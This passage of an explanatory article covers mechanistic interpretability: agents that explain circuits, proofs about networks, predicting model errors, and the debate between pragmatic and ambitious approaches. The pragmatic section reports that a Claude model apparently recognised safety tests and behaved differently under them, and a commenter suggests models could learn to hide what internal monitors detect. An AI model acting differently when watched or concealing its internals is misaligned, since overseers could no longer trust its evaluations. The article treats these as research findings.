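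## Who could write and read larger programs, and what they would be used for

Hayes and colleagues used a language model to write attention-head programs for a few cents each, but people worked out most of the programs for whole behaviours by hand. If language models contain larger programs, someone has to write them down, and someone has to read or at least check them.

### Explanation as program synthesis

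In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued that the hard part of mechanistic interpretability is thinking of the right hypothesis. He compared this step to program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. In his view, researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing toy tasks whose solutions they already knew. Engineers use neural networks for tasks that nobody can program, so success on toy tasks is weak evidence about the failures that matter in practice.

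The search gets harder quickly as programs get longer. If each line can be one of 20 operations, there are 8,000 possible three-line programs and about 10²⁶ possible 20-line programs. Jiang and colleagues searched by making random edits and found many short programs but missed a 20-line one.

Researchers who have the weights don't need to search blindly for a program, however, because the D-RASP pipeline starts from an exact translation of the network and removes lines. Casper's objection applies more to the next step, working out what the remaining lines compute. Even in small networks, people had to read most of those lines from heat maps, and they already knew what task the network performed.

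Knowing a solution can also mislead, as it would for anyone who expected a language model to add column by column.

Casper concluded that mechanistic interpretability could scale only if software generated the hypotheses. One reply was that full automation is unnecessary as long as human labour grows much more slowly than the network.

### Agents as circuit explainers

An AI agent is a language model that can run code and act on the results over many steps. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had agents propose competing explanations of single features and neurons, then test them on new prompts. These explanations were better than labels written in one attempt.

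To explain a circuit, an agent also has to work out how several components perform a task together. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested this on 84 circuits with 163 components. The right explanations were known because the circuits came from a collection whose designers compiled RASP programs with Tracr, then retrained the networks so that the weights looked more natural but each component kept its role.

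The agent received examples of inputs and outputs and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it examined the activity, wrote a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in the network. If the test failed, it could revise the hypothesis, up to a limit of three. It then assigned the component one of five roles, described it in English, and stated what task the whole circuit performs.

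| Model used as the agent | Right role | Description score (0 to 1) | Right task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The figures for roles are less impressive than they look. Of the 163 components, 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention components. Three of the five roles also total 120 components, and the other two total 43, which suggests that each role belongs to only one type of component. If so, an agent that always gave the most common role for each type would be right 64 percent of the time without studying the network.

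The three commercial models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. Most failures came during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but about half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were often incomplete. Many errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions shifted by the marker at the start of the text.

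Other errors came from vague hypotheses. In a network that multiplies each number by the length of the list, one MLP computes the length. An agent suggested that this MLP "applies a non-linear transformation to each token", which is true of almost any MLP. The agent then proposed disabling a few neurons, which would not have tested even that claim.

The agents also got many answers right without testing them, so a correct description is not evidence that the agent tested it. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Claude still identified 65 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 60 percent. On a subset of 31 tasks, they tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, and let it choose its own procedure. It identified the task as often as the structured agent did, but it intervened in the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

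Another problem with famous circuits is that an agent may have memorized the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that Claude could list the exact attention heads in the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about John and Mary without running any experiments. It could also guess an algorithm much like the published one for another circuit.

To reduce this risk, Khan and colleagues took a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B from a paper that came out after the agents' training data ended. Human raters judged the descriptions of the circuit's ten components:

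| Model used as the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the highest description score on the small circuits but did worst here, because it often mistook signals that only correlate with the answer for causes of it. Good results on small artificial circuits may therefore not carry over to language models.

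These results show that agents can do a limited part of the work. Researchers had already found the circuits, which had two components on average, and the agents wrote English descriptions rather than programs that could replace the components.

Later in 2026, researchers also had agents work in the opposite direction, from a task to weights. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), a coding agent writes a transformer's weights directly, without training, and a second agent judges whether people could understand each change. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) suggests that such networks, with a description of every unit, could become test cases for interpretability methods, but models would first have to learn to write weights that look more like trained ones. Researchers could then measure how often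 a method misses a program they know is there.

### Programs that only an AI can read

An agent might one day write a correct program that is too long for anyone to read. People could still run it, compare its output with the model's, and test its variables by intervention. They would know that the program predicts the model and could use it for forecasting, but they would not understand why its predictions are right.

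They could also ask an agent to read the program for them. Agents are already good at reading difficult code. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares agents with human experts on two tasks that require understanding compiled software. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best experts and finished roughly four to seven times faster. But people wrote that software, whereas a program extracted from a network may not follow any human conventions.

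An agent's account of a program would need its own tests. In *HWRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on computer chips, agents with a complete specification could find planted defects largely without reading the chip's structure, so their pass rate did not indicate whether they understood it. A better test for a network would be one that an agent can't pass using inputs and outputs alone. For example, the agent could predict the result of an interchange intervention for which two algorithms give different results, even though both give the right answer on every ordinary input.

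*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts also review a random sample of automated explanations, perhaps 5 percent, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged. This would give a good estimate of how many explanations are wrong, but it would probably miss a single dangerous mistake, since one misleading explanation among 100,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of being in the sample. The paper also proposes having several models explain the same component, because one model's systematic errors could affect everything it writes.

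Perhaps people could read only the part of the program that bears on their question. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Leo Gao, objects that readers would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. In well-organised software, programmers can often rule this out quickly because they limit which variables each function can read or change. A transformer has no such limits, because all its layers share the residual stream. A long program would need similar limits between its parts before anyone could safely read it in pieces.

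### Verified code and compact proofs

How complete a program must be depends on its use. The most demanding use is a formal guarantee, a proof that a system will never do a certain thing.

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that AI systems should extract the algorithms that neural networks have learned and rewrite them as ordinary code. The AI would also supply a proof that the code meets a specification, and people would then run the code instead of the network. They wouldn't have to understand the code or the proof, but they would have to trust the specification and a small program that checks proofs. A program that only an AI can read would therefore be good enough for this use.

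Michaud and colleagues' verified program for adding binary numbers is a small example of code that replaces a network. Such code doesn't have to reproduce the network's mistakes, but it does have to perform about as well, which for a language model means including an enormous number of facts and small rules. Nobody can yet write a precise specification for most of what people want from a language model, such as not deceiving its users. Casper also doubted that interpretability would lead to guarantees about a network's behavior, because tiny changes to an input can make networks behave in completely unexpected ways.

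The alternative is to prove something about the network itself, as Gross and colleagues did in 2024. Their transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Proving something by checking every input requires running the network 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) times.

A shorter proof can use the mechanism, in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The proof puts similar inputs into groups and checks only the worst case in each. For instance, grouping by three numbers instead of four leaves at most 262,144 groups. But if the worst case in a group might fail, the proof can't count any input in that group as correct, even if the network gets nearly all of them right.

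Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but the loss was smaller when the proof relied on a more faithful account of the mechanism. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee can therefore be used together to measure how well the mechanism is understood.

The main obstacle was the small irregularities left in the weights after the main pattern has been described. Suppose 100 of these each change the network's score by 0.01, up or down, and an answer becomes wrong if the total change reaches 0.5. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.1, and the network will almost always be right. But a proof has to allow for all 100 having the same sign, which gives a total of 1, so it can't guarantee the answer. In a deeper network, these worst cases build up from layer to layer.

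### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Predicting errors requires much less than a proof. For example, Gao and colleagues' bracket mechanism described only one behaviour, but it was enough to predict failures on long lists.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few variables can predict if a model's answer is right. This is not the team that developed D-RASP. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tasks for which earlier work had proposed an algorithm, including the price task that Wu and colleagues studied in Alpaca.

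Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Use interchange interventions to find where the model stores a variable, such as whether a price is above the lower bound.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the variable's value.
3. Put that value into runs on several older prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

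If the outputs follow the algorithm, the model has probably computed the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer is more likely to be right. The method doesn't need the correct answer to the new prompt or any examples of wrong answers.

Huang, Tao and colleagues then changed the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They compared their method with the model's own confidence and with a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the residual stream at the prompt's last token. Each score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The confidence column gives the best score from four versions of the confidence measure.

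| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a price, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Complete a sentence with the right name, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | above 0.99 |
| Recall a fact, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Answer exam questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
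| Follow an instruction, longer text | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested. Its advantage was mostly on unfamiliar prompts. On ordinary price prompts, the classifier scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, but the classifier fell to 0.63 when the currency changed. It had probably learned features that correlate with right answers in familiar prompts but don't help produce them.

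The method works less well when researchers know little about the algorithm. The exam questions cover subjects from law to abstract algebra and have little in common besides their multiple-choice format. On ordinary versions of these questions, the model's confidence predicted errors slightly better than counterfactual simulation did.

A variable can also pass an intervention test and still be a poor predictor of whether the model's answer is right. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output, but the model computed them correctly even when its final answer was wrong. In the price task, for instance, a model could read both bounds correctly and then compare them incorrectly. Researchers therefore need a variable near the step that fails, and they may not know in advance which step that is.

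This use also takes more computation than reading off a confidence score, because every prediction requires several extra runs of the model. It predicts only whether an answer is wrong, while a complete program could also predict what the wrong answer will be.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether the demanding uses justify the effort. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The field's progress had disappointed the team. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, models compensated for ablated parts, and readable models showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the most capable ones. The team thinks that networks have some clear structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and that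 nearly all progress so far has been on the clear structure.

The team now chooses "proxy tasks", problems in current models that resemble those it expects in more powerful ones, and tries the simplest methods first. In its main example, which comes from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's internal values, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the vector from a single pair of prompts, without working out how the model recognises a test. The team acknowledges that subtracting the vector might itself have caused some of this behaviour, but doubts it.

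Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, made the case for full understanding days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing in a personal capacity. He compares simple experiments on a model's behaviour to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows the whole state of a program and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works will be better able to tell when it will stop working on a new kind of model.

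A commenter adds that if developers train or select models to look good on a simple internal signal, the models may learn to hide what the signal detects. A full understanding of the models might be harder to evade, and AI could do much of the work needed to reach it.

Both sides want measurable progress but measure it differently:

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Solving a proxy task better than simpler methods | Replacing parts of a model with explanations, or passing causal scrubbing, without making the model worse |
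| Main weakness | The proxy may not resemble the real problem | On the strictest measures, every existing method scores zero, as Gao admits |

The pragmatic team has already applied its standard to its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected classifiers built on their features to be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. They mostly weren't, and the team scaled back this research. Huang, Tao and colleagues' variables did remain reliable on such inputs, perhaps because interventions had shown that the model uses them.

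A complex method from ambitious research would count against the pragmatic position if it verifiably worked on an important proxy task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team would welcome such a method. The team also accepts that its case is weaker for anyone who is confident that AI with general human-level abilities is far off, or will be very different from today's language models. A commenter objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific discoveries. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

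Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but doesn't name a result that would convince him of this. Judging by his own measures, one such result would be scores that stop improving as the tests become stricter. He also suggests a milestone, a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018 as its first GPT model. Repeated failure to build one would be evidence against his approach, as would continued failure on ARC's much smaller networks.

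The dispute was still open in November 2026, when Barez and colleagues described both approaches as active lines of research. They think models designed to be readable belong partly to both, because such models combine a practical change in training with the aim of full understanding. But they consider it unclear whether these models can ever be completely understood. They treat automation as a separate line of research that could help either approach.

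A program that explains only one of a model's behaviours could meet both standards. To pass the pragmatic test, it would have to predict the model's errors on unfamiliar inputs better than confidence scores and simple classifiers do. If it also passed causal scrubbing, it would count as progress by Gao's measures too.
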